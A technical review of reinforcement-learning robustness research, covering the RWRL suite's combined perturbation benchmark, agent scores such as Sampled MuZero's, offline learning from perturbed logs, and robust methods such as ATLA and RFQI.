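Real machines rarely have just one fault. A robot that receives its commands late probably has noisy sensors too, and its joints wear with use. The RWRL suite's combined benchmark imitates this by applying nearly all of the suite's challenges at once, except the safety constraints and the mixed reward. It has three difficulty levels for each of the four bodies, making 12 tasks.

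| Perturbation | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action delay | 3 steps | 6 steps | 9 steps |
| Observation delay | 3 steps | 6 steps | 9 steps |
| Reward delay | 10 steps | 20 steps | 40 steps |
| Time each action lasts | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps |
| Noise on actions (standard deviation) | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Noise on observations (standard deviation) | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Stuck sensors (probability, length) | 1%, 1 step | 5%, 5 steps | 10%, 10 steps |
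| Dropped sensors (probability, length) | 1%, 1 step | 5%, 5 steps | 10%, 10 steps |
| Dummy inputs | 10 | 20 | 50 |
| Changing physics (cart-pole's pole length) | 0.9–1.1 | 0.7–1.7 | 0.5–2.3 |

Actions at Easy last one step, which is normal, so nine perturbations are active at that level and ten at the other two. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues picked Easy values at which their agents still came close to the best return when facing one perturbation at a time. The same agents did far worse with all of them active at once. The table gives average returns with standard deviations, and each agent's loss relative to its own return on the nominal task.

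| Task | Level | D4PG | Loss | DMPO | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole swing-up | Easy | 482 ± 85 | 44% | 464 ± 89 | 46% |
| | Medium | 175 ± 52 | 80% | 156 ± 36 | 82% |
| | Hard | 108 ± 58 | 87% | 138 ± 56 | 84% |
| Walker walk | Easy | 514 ± 70 | 48% | 474 ± 75 | 51% |
| | Medium | 75 ± 17 | 92% | 65 ± 17 | 93% |
| | Hard | 60 ± 18 | 94% | 63 ± 19 | 94% |
| Quadruped walk | Easy | 788 ± 87 | 21% | 568 ± 211 | 43% |
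| | Medium | 268 ± 136 | 73% | 180 ± 92 | 82% |
| | Hard | 281 ± 123 | 72% | 145 ± 93 | 86% |
| Humanoid walk | Easy | 103 ± 22 | 89% | 1.3 ± 1.1 | 99.8% |
| | Medium | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 99.9% | 1.3 ± 0.9 | 99.8% |
| | Hard | 1.3 ± 0.8 | 99.9% | 1.4 ± 0.8 | 99.8% |

A return of 1.3 is roughly what a humanoid would earn for one perfect step out of 1,000. The Medium setting causes most of the drop in return, and Hard adds little. D4PG scored 13 points higher on the quadruped at Hard than at Medium, but that difference is tiny compared with the spread.

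The agents also became much less consistent. D4PG's standard deviation on the quadruped task rose from 0.3 in the nominal setting to 87 in the Easy setting. Some of this variation is unavoidable because the length of the quadruped's shins changes between episodes.

### How much of the loss comes from interaction

Nine small losses can combine into a large one even if the perturbations don't affect each other. Suppose each perturbation at Easy cuts the return by 5% and the losses compound. The agent then keeps 0.95⁹, or 63%, of its return.

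If the perturbations did not make each other worse, each would have to lower D4PG's score by about 3% on the quadruped, 6% on cart-pole, 7% on the walker and 22% on the humanoid to explain its Easy scores. The first three losses are compatible with a score "close to" the best, but the humanoid's is not. The humanoid therefore gives the clearest evidence that the perturbations make each other worse. On the other three bodies, much of the loss at Easy could come simply from the number of perturbations.

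The Hard scores are weaker evidence that the perturbations interact, because D4PG struggled with most of the hard settings even one at a time. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues published no scores for pairs of perturbations, or for the full set with one removed, so their results don't show which combinations do the most harm.

Some interactions between the perturbations follow from their definitions. Action and observation delays add up, so the agents face total delays of 6, 12 and 18 steps at the three levels. D4PG struggled with a nine-step delay even without other perturbations. A stuck sensor makes its readings older still. At the Hard level, a reading may be 19 steps old when the agent receives it and 28 when the agent's response takes effect.

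### Why noise makes a delay more costly

A simple model shows how two perturbations can do more harm together than the sum of their separate effects. Take a system described by one number, x, which a controller tries to hold at zero:

x(t+1) = a·x(t) + u(t−n) + w(t).

Here u is the controller's push, which takes effect n steps after the controller chooses it. The term w is a random disturbance with mean zero and variance σ², drawn independently at every step. If a is greater than 1, any deviation grows on its own, as it does for a pole balanced upright.

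The push chosen at time t first affects x(t+n+1). Applying the equation n + 1 times gives

x(t+n+1) = aⁿ⁺¹x(t) + [aⁿu(t−n) + … + a·u(t−1)] + u(t) + [w(t+n) + a·w(t+n−1) + … + aⁿw(t)].

A controller that sees x(t) and remembers its last n pushes knows the first term and the first bracket. It can choose u(t) to cancel them exactly. The second bracket contains disturbances that have not yet happened, so no controller can cancel it. The variance that remains is

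σ² × (1 + a² + a⁴ + … + a²ⁿ).

In this model, a delay adds lasting variance only when there is noise. Without noise (σ = 0), a controller that keeps a record of its pushes brings the system to zero n + 1 steps after the start and holds it there, so the remaining variance is zero. With noise but no delay (n = 0), the variance is σ². With both, and a = 1.1, it is 5.4σ² for a delay of three steps and 27σ² for nine.

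The next table shows the formula's results for the total delays and action noise of the combined benchmark. It compares an unstable system with a stable one (a = 0.9), which drifts back to zero without control.

| Level | Total delay | σ | Variance ÷ σ², stable | Variance ÷ σ², unstable | Standard deviation of x, unstable | Standard deviation of push, unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 6 | 0.1 | 4.1 | 13 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
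| Medium | 12 | 0.3 | 4.9 | 52 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| Hard | 18 | 1.0 | 5.2 | 173 | 13 | 6.1 |

As the delay increases, the multiplier never exceeds 5.3 for the stable system but grows without limit for the unstable one. This fits the benchmark results at Easy, where the quadruped loses least and the humanoid loses most.

The last column shows that action limits are also a problem. To cancel everything it can predict, the controller needs pushes with a standard deviation of aⁿ⁺¹σ, but Control Suite limits actions to values between −1 and 1. At Medium, about a third of the ideal pushes would exceed that limit, and at Hard 87% would. If the pushes are too weak, deviations keep growing until the system is out of control. A humanoid falling over is a similar failure, which may be why the humanoid's score drops to almost nothing instead of declining gradually.

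Sensor noise compounds with delay in the same way, because an error in the last reading grows by a factor of aⁿ⁺¹ before the resulting push takes effect.

The value a = 1.1 is only illustrative, since real bodies have many interacting parts, each unstable to a different degree. But the model shows that the best attainable score can fall sharply between Easy and Hard, so a low score at Hard may not mean the agent is poor. D4PG and DMPO were also at a disadvantage because they apparently kept no record of their past actions, and so could not make the predictions that the ideal controller makes.

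### Agents that tune their own settings

The first published improvement on these scores came from *A Self-Tuning Actor-Critic Algorithm* (Zahavy, Xu and colleagues, 2020). Its two agents, STAC and STACX, have a 256-unit LSTM memory and do no planning. They trained for 30 million steps, the same number as D4PG and DMPO.

Both agents adjust their own learning settings as they train. These include the discount factor, the weights of the different parts of the training objective, and how heavily to rely on experience from slightly older versions of the policy. In each update, the agent first changes its network using its current settings. It then scores the new network on a second objective whose settings stay fixed, calculates how a small change to each of its own settings would have altered that score, and moves them in the direction that would have improved it.

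The original baselines used settings from a search on unperturbed tasks, which may not have suited perturbed ones. Zahavy and colleagues compared their self-tuning agents with IMPALA, the algorithm those agents build on, which had the same memory but fixed settings. Self-tuning raised the average score on the combined benchmark, but it also raised scores on unperturbed tasks, so it seems to be a general improvement rather than a specific remedy for perturbations.

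STAC scored almost perfectly on cart-pole and the quadruped at the Easy level. STACX adds auxiliary versions of the policy, each with its own settings, to help the network learn useful features. This improved results on Atari games and on control from images, but STACX scored lower than STAC on tasks with direct sensor readings, including the combined benchmark.

STACX scored about 1 on the humanoid at every level. These scores are little evidence of the effect of perturbations, because Zahavy and colleagues' agents could not solve the humanoid even without perturbations. Tassa and colleagues had found the same weakness in A3C, an older relative of IMPALA, which scored 1.7 on the unperturbed humanoid walk while D4PG scored 960. On the unperturbed walker, A3C scored 744 and D4PG 983, but on cart-pole swing-up A3C scored 881 and D4PG 836. STACX also beat D4PG on cart-pole at Easy but not on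 the walker, which suggests that its results partly reflect how well this family of algorithms controls each body without perturbations.

### Sampled MuZero

*Learning and Planning in Complex Action Spaces* (Hubert, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2021) reports the best published scores on the original settings. Its agent, Sampled MuZero, extends MuZero, which learned Go, chess and Atari games by planning with a learned model of the game.

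MuZero's search covers every possible action, which is impossible in continuous control. Even if each of the humanoid's 21 action values were limited to seven levels, there would be about 560 quadrillion combinations. Sampled MuZero draws 20 candidate actions from its policy network and searches only among those.

Before each decision, the agent converts its observations into an internal state and runs 50 simulations with its learned model. Each simulation follows a path through a tree of possible futures, adds one new state at the end and estimates the return from there. At each branch, it takes the action with the highest value of

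Q(s, a) + c · π̂(s, a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a)).

Q is the action's average return so far, N(s) is the number of visits to all actions at that branch, and N(s, a) is the number of visits to this one. The weight π̂ depends on the policy network and corrects for the sampling, and c is about 1.25. The second term favours actions the search has seldom tried. For example, if 20 actions have equal weights and 20 visits in total, the term is 0.28 for an untried action and 0.06 for one with four visits.

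During training, the agent chooses each candidate action with probability proportional to its number of visits, and the policy network learns to reproduce those proportions. In tests, the agent takes the action with the most visits.

For the combined benchmark, Hubert and colleagues added an LSTM to Sampled MuZero and gave it the last four observations at each step. They trained the LSTM over eight steps at a time, so it could learn from patterns up to 32 time steps long. The table compares the results, averaged over three seeds, with those of D4PG and STACX. The last column shows the share of D4PG's lost return that Sampled MuZero recovered, where 100% would match D4PG's return on the nominal task.

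| Task | Level | D4PG | STACX | Sampled MuZero | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole swing-up | Easy | 482 | 734 | 861 | 100% |
| | Medium | 175 | 399 | 517 | 50% |
| | Hard | 108 | 135 | 245 | 18% |
| Walker walk | Easy | 514 | 488 | 960 | 95% |
| | Medium | 75 | 94 | 449 | 41% |
| | Hard | 60 | 58 | 71 | 1% |
| Quadruped walk | Easy | 788 | 866 | 987 | 95% |
| | Medium | 268 | 466 | 946 | 93% |
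| | Hard | 281 | 352 | 348 | 9% |
| Humanoid walk | Easy | 103 | 1.2 | 289 | 22% |
| | Medium | 1.3 | 1.2 | 109 | 12% |
| | Hard | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 0% |

At the Easy level, Sampled MuZero recovered nearly all of the lost return on three of the four bodies. The information needed to do the task was therefore still available, and most of D4PG's loss there was a failure of the agent. The Medium results are more impressive, because the quadruped lost only about 5% of its nominal return with a total delay of 12 steps, and the walker still earned nearly half of its nominal return although its sensors were almost never all working at once.

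At the Hard level, Hubert and colleagues' agent has a clear lead only on cart-pole, so their claim that it significantly outperformed the baselines at all three levels is too strong. STACX was slightly ahead on the quadruped, no agent made real progress on the humanoid, and the 11-point gain over D4PG on the walker is smaller than D4PG's standard deviation.

Their comparison also leaves out STAC, which scored higher than STACX on average on this benchmark. Sampled MuZero's lead on cart-pole and the quadruped at the Easy level would be much smaller if compared with STAC's almost perfect scores.

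### Memory, planning or something else

Sampled MuZero differs from the earlier agents in several ways at once:

| | D4PG and DMPO | STACX | Sampled MuZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | None described | LSTM | LSTM and the last four observations |
| Planning | None | None | 50 simulations per decision |
| Stored experience | 1–2 million steps | None | Up to 1 million steps |
| Main network | Three layers of 200–300 units | Two layers of 256 units, plus LSTM | Twenty layers of 512 units, plus LSTM |
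| Random seeds | 5 | 3 | 3 |

Memory is probably necessary for much of the recovery, because many of the perturbations hide the state. But it is not sufficient, since STACX had a memory and still scored lower than D4PG on the walker at the Easy level, although its underlying algorithm may explain the lower score.

Planning isn't necessary on every task, since STAC came close to a perfect score on two of them without it. The strongest evidence for planning comes from the walker, where Sampled MuZero scored 960 at Easy and 449 at Medium, and no other agent scored above 514 and 94. Even there, it is doubtful that the agent benefits from looking ahead to the results of its actions. At Easy, an action takes effect three steps after the agent chooses it, and the reward for that step arrives ten steps later. To reach that reward, the search would have to follow a single line of actions 13 steps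 deep, using about a quarter of its 50 simulations. The reward arrives 26 steps after the choice at Medium and 49 at Hard.

Because its branches are short, the search must rely heavily on the learned estimates of return at their ends. Learning the model may matter more than searching with it, because a network can predict future rewards accurately under a delay only if its internal state contains the actions still in the queue. A policy based on that state would benefit even without a search.

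Two features of the design may also explain the poor results at Hard. The model is deterministic, so it predicts a single outcome for each action, but the noise at Hard makes many outcomes possible. Rewards at Hard also arrive 40 steps after the agent earns them, while the LSTM learns over only 32 steps. Neither explanation has been tested, and the second can be only a partial one, because 40-step reward delays alone did little harm to agents without memory.

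Extra experience probably doesn't explain Sampled MuZero's lead. STACX, D4PG and DMPO all had 30 million steps, and Hubert and colleagues gave their agent 25 million frames to learn the difficult Control Suite tasks from images. If they used a similar budget for the combined benchmark, Sampled MuZero had no more data than the others. But it had a far larger network and was scored under easier conditions. Its scores come from 100 test episodes in which it always took its preferred action, whereas D4PG's come from training episodes, which apparently include the random variation D4PG adds to its actions to explore.

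Two experiments would settle much of this. One would give D4PG an LSTM and a record of its past actions. The other would let a trained Sampled MuZero act directly from its policy network, without searching. Hubert and colleagues did not publish either for these tasks.

The benchmark also leaves out the time that planning takes. On a physical machine, running 50 simulations would add to the delay that planning is supposed to overcome. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues made a similar point in 2020, citing the original MuZero paper among examples of planning methods that may require too much computation to run in real time.

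### A world model trained before the perturbations begin

All of these agents learned from scratch on the perturbed task, which took tens of millions of steps. An engineer would more likely train an agent in a clean simulator and then let it adapt to the real machine. In *Mastering the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark from Pixels*, Rajeswar, Mazzaglia and colleagues (2022) tested a version of this approach on the walker and the quadruped.

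Their agent, a version of Dreamer, first explored the unperturbed simulation for two million frames, rewarded only for reaching situations its model predicted poorly. It then had 100,000 frames, or about 100 episodes, to learn to walk with the perturbations on. In this stage it used a planner called Dyna-MPC, which predicts the results of several hundred short action sequences, keeps the most promising, and searches again around them.

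The researchers compared the pretrained agent with Dreamer agents that learned the perturbed task from scratch. With the same 100,000 frames, the pretrained agent generally did better. On the quadruped at Easy and Medium, it also beat a Dreamer agent trained for one million frames and came fairly close to one trained for two million. On the walker, it came close to those two agents only at Easy. Pretraining on surprising situations worked much better than pretraining on random actions at Easy and Medium, which suggests that what an agent learns about the unperturbed body helps it control the perturbed one if it has explored the body thoroughly.

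The agent needed less experience only on the perturbed task. Counting its pretraining, it used 2.1 million frames, slightly more than the longest-trained Dreamer agent. This is worthwhile if clean simulation is easy to run and time on the machine is scarce.

Rajeswar and colleagues also provide some evidence on planning, though only from tasks without perturbations. They measured performance as a percentage of Dreamer's score after two million frames of training on each task. With one method of exploration, adding the planner, Dyna-MPC, raised the average from 83% to 89%. This gain is modest, and the agent had most of its advantage over earlier methods without the planner. Dyna-MPC plans only five steps ahead. With the six-step action delay at Medium, none of the actions it considers would take effect within those five steps, so its choices would depend entirely on the critic's estimate of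 what follows.

These results aren't directly comparable with Sampled MuZero's. The agent gets camera images instead of joint sensor readings, so the researchers left out sensor noise, sensor faults and dummy inputs. They also left out the observation delay, which halves the total delay to 3, 6 and 9 steps. On the other hand, the agent has to work out the body's position from images, and it had far less experience of the task. The researchers published the scores as a chart, without exact figures.

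### How much is left to recover

Sampled MuZero's score of 71 on the walker at the Hard level could mean that it is a poor agent for the task or that no agent could do much better. We can't tell which from the published results, because nobody has calculated the best attainable return at any level.

The best attainable return with the perturbations is at least as high as the best score so far, and it is unlikely to be much higher than the best score without them. *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports top averages of 881 on cart-pole swing-up and 984 on walker walk, both without perturbations. On the quadruped, D4PG's score of 999 is still higher than the 2026 results.

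| Task and level | Best score so far | Approximate upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole, Easy | 861 | 881 |
| Walker, Easy | 960 | 984 |
| Quadruped, Medium | 946 | 999 |
| Cart-pole, Hard | 245 | 881 |
| Walker, Hard | 71 | 984 |

Agents have almost nothing left to gain in the first three rows, so these tasks can no longer separate good agents from excellent ones. In the last two rows, the limits are so far apart that they provide almost no information. The upper limits are also not strict, because a change in physics can make a body easier to control, as with a short pole, which takes less effort to swing up.

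Researchers could get a better upper limit by training an agent that receives the true current state and the queued actions but still faces the action delay, action noise and changing physics. If it also scored about 70 on the walker at Hard, the low scores would probably be due to the actuators, and better memory would not help. If it scored 900, the missing return would depend on what an agent can infer from poor sensors, and much of it might be recoverable. The limit would still be approximate, because this agent might not learn the best policy either.

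The 2022 study with camera images appears to be the latest published run of the combined settings, and Sampled MuZero's scores from 2021 still appear to be the best on the original version. Agents have since improved a lot on the nominal tasks. The best agent in the 2026 comparison averaged 901 on humanoid walk after one million steps, while D4PG needed 30 million to reach 934. No one seems to have tested whether agents that learn this quickly also cope better with the combined perturbations.

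## Learning from logs of a perturbed system

Few owners of a real system would let an agent practise on it for as long as the agents in the combined benchmark did. But a cooling plant or a factory robot usually already runs under a controller, often a set of hand-written rules, and its owner has plenty of records of what that controller did. In offline reinforcement learning, an agent tries to learn a better policy from such records alone, without acting on the system. The records are a fixed log of observations, actions and rewards, and the behaviour policy that produced them may be unknown.

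### Overrated actions

D4PG and DMPO already learn from stored experience, so it might seem that they could learn from a log too. Online, however, their stores keep filling with the results of their latest behaviour. Many algorithms estimate the value of an action with the update

Q(s, a) ← r + γ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′).

The log contains s, a, r and s′, but the Q-learning target uses the maximum estimated value over all possible actions in s′, including actions never logged in that state. The network has to extrapolate values for those actions, and the maximum tends to select the action whose value is most overestimated.

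Suppose ten actions are each worth 50, and the network's estimates have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 2. The highest of the ten estimates is then about 53 on average. If this error recurs at every later step, the updates add it up, and with γ = 0.99 the total overestimate approaches 300, although no true discounted value on a Control Suite task can exceed 100. An online agent would try the overrated action, earn less than estimated and lower its estimate, but an offline learner never gets that correction. D4PG doesn't take an explicit maximum, but its actor moves towards actions that the critic rates highly, which has the same effect.

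Dulac-Arnold and colleagues describe several remedies. Some methods keep the policy close to the actions in the log, and others learn a model of the system and use it to plan or to train a policy. Critic-regularised regression (CRR) imitates the log selectively. In its simplest form, it maximises

Σ log π(a | s), over logged pairs (s, a) with Q(s, a) > V(s),

where V(s) is the average value of the policy's own actions in s. If the log contains two actions for a state, worth 8 and 12, CRR copies only the better one. Behaviour cloning, the plainest form of imitation, copies both. CRR therefore needs a log with some variety, because a controller that always does the same thing in the same state leaves it nothing to choose between.

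### What a perturbed log hides

Delays make the rows of a log misleading. With the Easy delays of the combined benchmark, row 20 of an episode would contain the following:

| Field in row 20 | What it contains | Link to the agent's actions |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | The state at step 17 | |
| Action | The agent's choice at step 20 | Takes effect at step 23 |
| Reward | The reward earned at step 10 | Earned with the action chosen at step 7 |
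| Next observation | The state at step 18 | Caused by the action chosen at step 14 |

A learner that treats each row as an ordinary transition wrongly attributes both the next observation and the reward to the action chosen at step 20.

*NeoRL-2* (Gao, Tu and colleagues, 2025) warns that when the behaviour policy is a feedback controller, its data can teach a model incorrect transitions. Suppose a controller opens a water gate whenever the flow at the far end of a pipe is low, and the extra water takes a while to arrive. The log then shows open gates alongside low flow, so a model trained on it may predict that opening the gate reduces the flow.

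The public logs of the perturbed RWRL tasks have some of these gaps. According to the dataset catalogue of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, each observation in the Easy cart-pole log consists of three position values, two velocities and the ten dummy inputs. It does not include the queue of pending actions or a flag for a stuck or dropped sensor. A learner can recover the pending actions from earlier rows, because the catalogue stores whole episodes in order, but it has to infer which readings are faulty.

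### The 2020 offline experiment

Dulac-Arnold and colleagues produced their logs by training three DMPO agents with different random starting weights, taking a snapshot of each at about 75% of its final performance, and pooling the episodes. On the nominal cart-pole, the behaviour policy had a return of about 640. The logs ranged from 100 episodes for cart-pole to 20,000 for the humanoid. The researchers aimed for about four times as many episodes as an agent needs to converge online.

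They gave these logs to CRR and to an offline version of D4PG, which used the log as a store of experience that never changed. Even without perturbations, D4PG failed on all four tasks. CRR reached a decent return on the walker and the quadruped but did not learn properly on cart-pole or the humanoid. Larger logs made little difference. (The text once calls the successful algorithm ABM, a different method, but the captions and the description of the experiment say CRR.)

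They then repeated the procedure with the Easy perturbations, using only the largest logs. They excluded the humanoid because DMPO's return on it was about 1, so there was no behaviour worth logging. Neither learner reached a reasonable return on cart-pole or the walker. On the quadruped, CRR learned to walk, though its return was still well below the best, and D4PG failed again.

| Task | CRR, nominal | CRR, Easy | Offline D4PG |
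|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole swing-up | Failed | Failed | Failed |
| Walker walk | Decent | Failed | Failed |
| Quadruped walk | Decent | Usable but sub-optimal | Failed |
| Humanoid walk | Failed | No log | Failed (nominal only) |

These failures are more serious because the target was low. If the Easy snapshots also had 75% of DMPO's final return, they scored only about 350 on cart-pole and the walker. As far as the 2020 paper shows, DMPO had no memory, so each logged action depended only on the observation logged with it, and a learner without memory could in principle have copied it. Improving on DMPO is harder because the learner must work out which earlier action caused each result, and the description of the experiment doesn't mention giving either learner the earlier rows.

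Pooling logs from three policies may also have made imitation harder. One snapshot might start a swing-up by pushing left and another by pushing right, and a learner that averages the two would hardly push at all. Behaviour cloning would have been a useful check on this, but Dulac-Arnold and colleagues report no result for it. They conclude that agents must first improve on the online benchmark so that someone can record better logs. Sampled MuZero later came close to the nominal return on cart-pole and walker at the Easy level, so better logs are now possible for those two tasks.

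### The RL Unplugged release

Also in 2020, *RL Unplugged*, by Gulcehre, Wang and colleagues, released the RWRL logs in a larger collection for offline learning, alongside data from Atari games, the Control Suite and a set of locomotion tasks with camera images. The TensorFlow catalogue's version of the logs has 40 datasets, covering eight tasks in five sizes each. There are two tasks for each of four bodies, one with the Easy perturbations and one without. The table gives the number of 1,000-step episodes.

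| Task | 1% | 5% | 20% | 40% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole swing-up | 5 | 25 | 100 | 200 | 500 |
| Walker walk | 50 | 250 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 5,000 |
| Quadruped walk | 5 | 25 | 100 | 200 | 500 |
| Humanoid walk | 200 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 | 20,000 |

The two smallest sizes are new and are closer to the amount of data a machine's owner might have. Five episodes cover less than two minutes of operation at 50 decisions a second. The catalogue also lists Easy logs for the humanoid, which were excluded from the 2020 experiment as useless. If these logs come from the same kind of DMPO agent, they contain almost no walking, and a low score on them is weak evidence of the learner's ability.

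Gulcehre and colleagues published baseline scores for the other parts of the collection but none for the RWRL logs. Their Control Suite scores help to explain the 2020 failures because they include the nominal cart-pole and walker. The table compares behaviour cloning and offline D4PG with BRAC and RABM, two methods designed to learn from logs. BRAC penalises a policy for differing from the behaviour policy, and RABM keeps it close to a policy that selectively imitates the log.

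| Task | Episodes in log | Cloning | Offline D4PG | BRAC | RABM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole swing-up | 40 | 386 | 856 | 869 | 798 |
| Walker walk | 200 | 380 | 549 | 786 | 651 |
| Humanoid run | 3,000 | 382 | 2 | 10 | 303 |

In *RL Unplugged*, offline D4PG nearly matched its online return on cart-pole with only 40 episodes. In the RWRL experiment, it failed with at least 100 episodes of the same nominal task, most likely because of the kind of data it had. The 40 episodes are a sample from entire training runs, including the early attempts, and *RL Unplugged* even removed two-thirds of the successful episodes. The RWRL log contains only the behaviour of three fairly competent policies, so it has much less data on what happens after a bad push, and the critic can overrate one. However, the *RL Unplugged* networks were also much larger and their settings were tuned separately, so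 the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data.

Most researchers choose an offline algorithm's learning rate and other settings by running each candidate policy in the simulator and keeping the best. Gulcehre and colleagues call this online policy selection and warn that it makes offline learning look more useful than it is, since the owner of a real plant can't test dozens of policies on the plant. For some of their tasks, including walker walk, they instead reuse the settings that worked best on similar tasks. They allow online selection for all the RWRL logs, so scores on these logs may overstate how well the policies would perform in deployment.

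Other researchers disagreed about the value of the RWRL data. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found that, of the benchmarks it reviewed, only RWRL had environments that change over time. *AlphaStar Unplugged* (2023) dismissed the RWRL suite and *RL Unplugged* as too small and synthetic to capture the difficulties of real offline learning. The benchmark it introduced uses over a million StarCraft II games played by people, mostly amateurs, but the game doesn't include hardware problems such as worn joints or failing sensors.

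### NeoRL and a fairer baseline

NeoRL, first released in 2021, focuses on how the logs are collected rather than on the simulated machine. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2022) argue in *NeoRL* that the logs in earlier benchmarks contain far more exploration than a safe system would allow. They collect their logs with conservative policies and little noise. The tasks include industrial control, city energy management and three MuJoCo bodies. Each task has policies of low, medium and high quality and logs of 100, 1,000 or 10,000 trajectories.

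Qin and colleagues also object to the usual baseline, the average return in the log, and instead compare each method with the behaviour policy running without noise. Exploration adds random variation to a policy's actions, which lowers its return. Suppose a controller has a return of 900 in normal use but 700 while exploring to produce a log. An offline method that gets 800 beats the log's average, but replacing the controller with it would lower the return by 100. In their tests, some offline algorithms did worse than both the noise-free behaviour policy and behaviour cloning.

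NeoRL has no delays or sensor faults that could explain this, so narrow data alone can be enough to make an offline method fail. Researchers don't always use the benchmark's more realistic tasks, though. For example, *Model-based Offline RL via Robust Value-Aware Model Learning* (2026), like earlier studies, tests only on the three MuJoCo bodies.

### Delays, outside influences and constraints in NeoRL-2

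After applying offline learning in industry, Gao and colleagues added difficulties that the first benchmark lacked. NeoRL-2 has seven simulated tasks, and Polixir Technologies, the company that maintains it, lists the difficulties in each:

| Task | What the policy controls | Difficulties |
|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | The inlet gate of a 100-metre water pipe | Delay |
| Simglucose | Medication for a simulated diabetic patient | Delay, external factors |
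| RocketRecovery | A rocket landing in wind | External factors, little data |
| RandomFrictionHopper | A one-legged robot on ground of varying friction | External factors |
| DMSD | Forces on two masses linked by springs and dampers | Data from a traditional controller |
| SafetyHalfCheetah | A two-legged runner with safety limits | Constraints, little data |
| Fusion | A tokamak, a type of nuclear fusion device | Very little data |

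No task has more than two of these difficulties, while the RWRL suite's Easy setting combines nine perturbations. The external factors are also milder in one respect than the RWRL suite's changing physics, because the policy can observe the hopper's friction, which changes between episodes.

The delays come from the processes themselves instead of a fixed-length queue. In Pipeline, a change at the inlet travels the length of the pipe before it affects the outlet, and the target flow changes about three times per 1,000-step episode. In Simglucose, meals and medication act gradually.

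SafetyHalfCheetah ends the episode with a large penalty when the runner breaks a limit. Gao and colleagues point out that the logs of a safely operated system may contain no violations. A learner trained on such logs has no examples of what to avoid and must guess the values of forbidden actions. If it overestimates those values, it can choose actions that break the limits and reduce its return.

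Most of the logs contain 100,000 training steps, but the Fusion log has only 2,000. For six of the tasks, the behaviour policy is a partly trained SAC agent from the middle of the performance ranking. For DMSD it is a PID controller, the standard controller in industry, which sets the force from the current error, the accumulated past error and the error's rate of change. The accumulated error depends on every error since the start, so a single observation may not be enough to explain the controller's action. All the behaviour policies are deterministic, so a method like CRR has few alternatives to compare.

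### Can offline methods beat the policy behind the data?

Offline methods can learn good policies when the log is large and varied. Gulcehre and colleagues tested three of them on Atari logs that covered whole training runs, with 250 million steps per game, and found that they typically did at least as well as the best policy in the log. The offline agents in *AlphaStar Unplugged* won more than 90% of their games against an earlier agent that learned by imitating human players.

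Gao and colleagues tested leading offline algorithms on NeoRL-2 and found that, on most of its seven tasks, the learned policy was not significantly better than the behaviour policy. They had deliberately chosen mediocre behaviour policies, so there was room for improvement. The benchmark combines delays and constraints with narrow, deterministic data and has no varied logs of the same tasks for comparison, so the results don't show how much each of these contributed to the failure.

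Newer algorithms score higher than earlier ones. *Automatic Constraint Policy Optimization based on Continuous Constraint Interpolation Framework* (2026) reports the best score on four of the seven tasks and a total well above that of TD3+BC, the strongest earlier method. TD3+BC adds an imitation term to an ordinary online algorithm. A plant owner would also need to know by how much the new algorithm beats or trails the existing controller on each task, because a higher total can come from large gains on one or two tasks.

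## Whether methods built for robustness withstand several perturbations

The 2020 experiments used general-purpose agents that were not designed to handle delays, noise or altered dynamics. Many other algorithms, known as robust methods, are designed for such conditions. But as Gu, Shi and colleagues point out in *Robust Gymnasium* (2025), researchers usually design each method for a single type of disturbance and test it in its own environment. Success in such a test is weak evidence that the method can handle several disturbances at once.

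### Where robustness enters

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *RobustRLlib*, sort 17 robust methods by the part of the learning process that each one changes. Some of their examples are:

| What changes | Method | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rule | ATLA | Trains the policy on readings that an opponent has falsified |
| Learning rule | RFQI | Bases value estimates on unfavourable outcomes |
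| Training environment | Domain randomisation | Varies the simulator's physics between episodes |
| Training environment | RARL | Lets an opponent push the robot |
| Logged data | RAMBO | Adds short sequences from a pessimistic learned model |
| Logged data | FWM | Generates possible futures and learns from them |
| Cost estimates | RAMU, SPiDR | Treat uncertain outcomes as more dangerous |

ATLA (alternating training with learned adversaries) adds a second network, the adversary, which changes each reading by up to a limit ε before the agent receives it. The two networks take turns to train, and the adversary's reward is the negative of the agent's, so it learns to choose the most harmful errors. On the hopper, Chen and colleagues set ε to 0.075 on readings rescaled to a common spread. Suppose a body leans by 0.02 on that scale and the policy pushes with −10 times the lean. The right push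 is −0.2, but the adversary can change the reading to −0.055, which makes the policy push by +0.55, in the wrong direction. A policy that multiplies the lean by −2 would push by only +0.11. Training against the adversary therefore favours policies that react less sharply to small differences between readings, though such policies also correct real errors more slowly.

Domain randomisation changes the simulator, not the readings. Chen and colleagues' version with soft actor-critic (DR-SAC) randomly sets gravity, body shape and motor strength to between 90% and 110% of normal at the start of each episode for the hopper, half-cheetah and two-legged walker.

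RFQI learns from a log and applies the worst-case idea of a robust MDP to each value update. An ordinary update averages the values of the possible next states. RFQI instead uses

r + γ × min over q of Σ q(s′) V(s′),

where q is any distribution within a distance ρ of the one in the log. Suppose an action leads to a state worth 100 with a probability of 90% and to one worth 20 otherwise, for an average of 92. With ρ = 0.3, an opponent who can only reweight these two outcomes moves 30 percentage points from the good one to the bad one, and the average falls to 68. The agent would now prefer an action that always leads to a state worth 80.

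### The first shared tests

Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues (2024) built *RRLS*, a suite for comparing robust methods on six MuJoCo bodies. It changes up to three masses or friction values, or applies outside forces, but has no sensor noise or delays. They trained five algorithms on five of the bodies for five million steps, with ten seeds each, and tested them on a grid of masses and friction values. The table scales scores so that 0 matches TD3, an ordinary algorithm trained on the normal body, and 1 matches M2TD3, which trains against an opponent that picks the most harmful physics.

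| Method | Worst case | Average over the grid |
|---|---|---|
| TD3 | 0 | 0 |
| M2TD3 | 1 | 1 |
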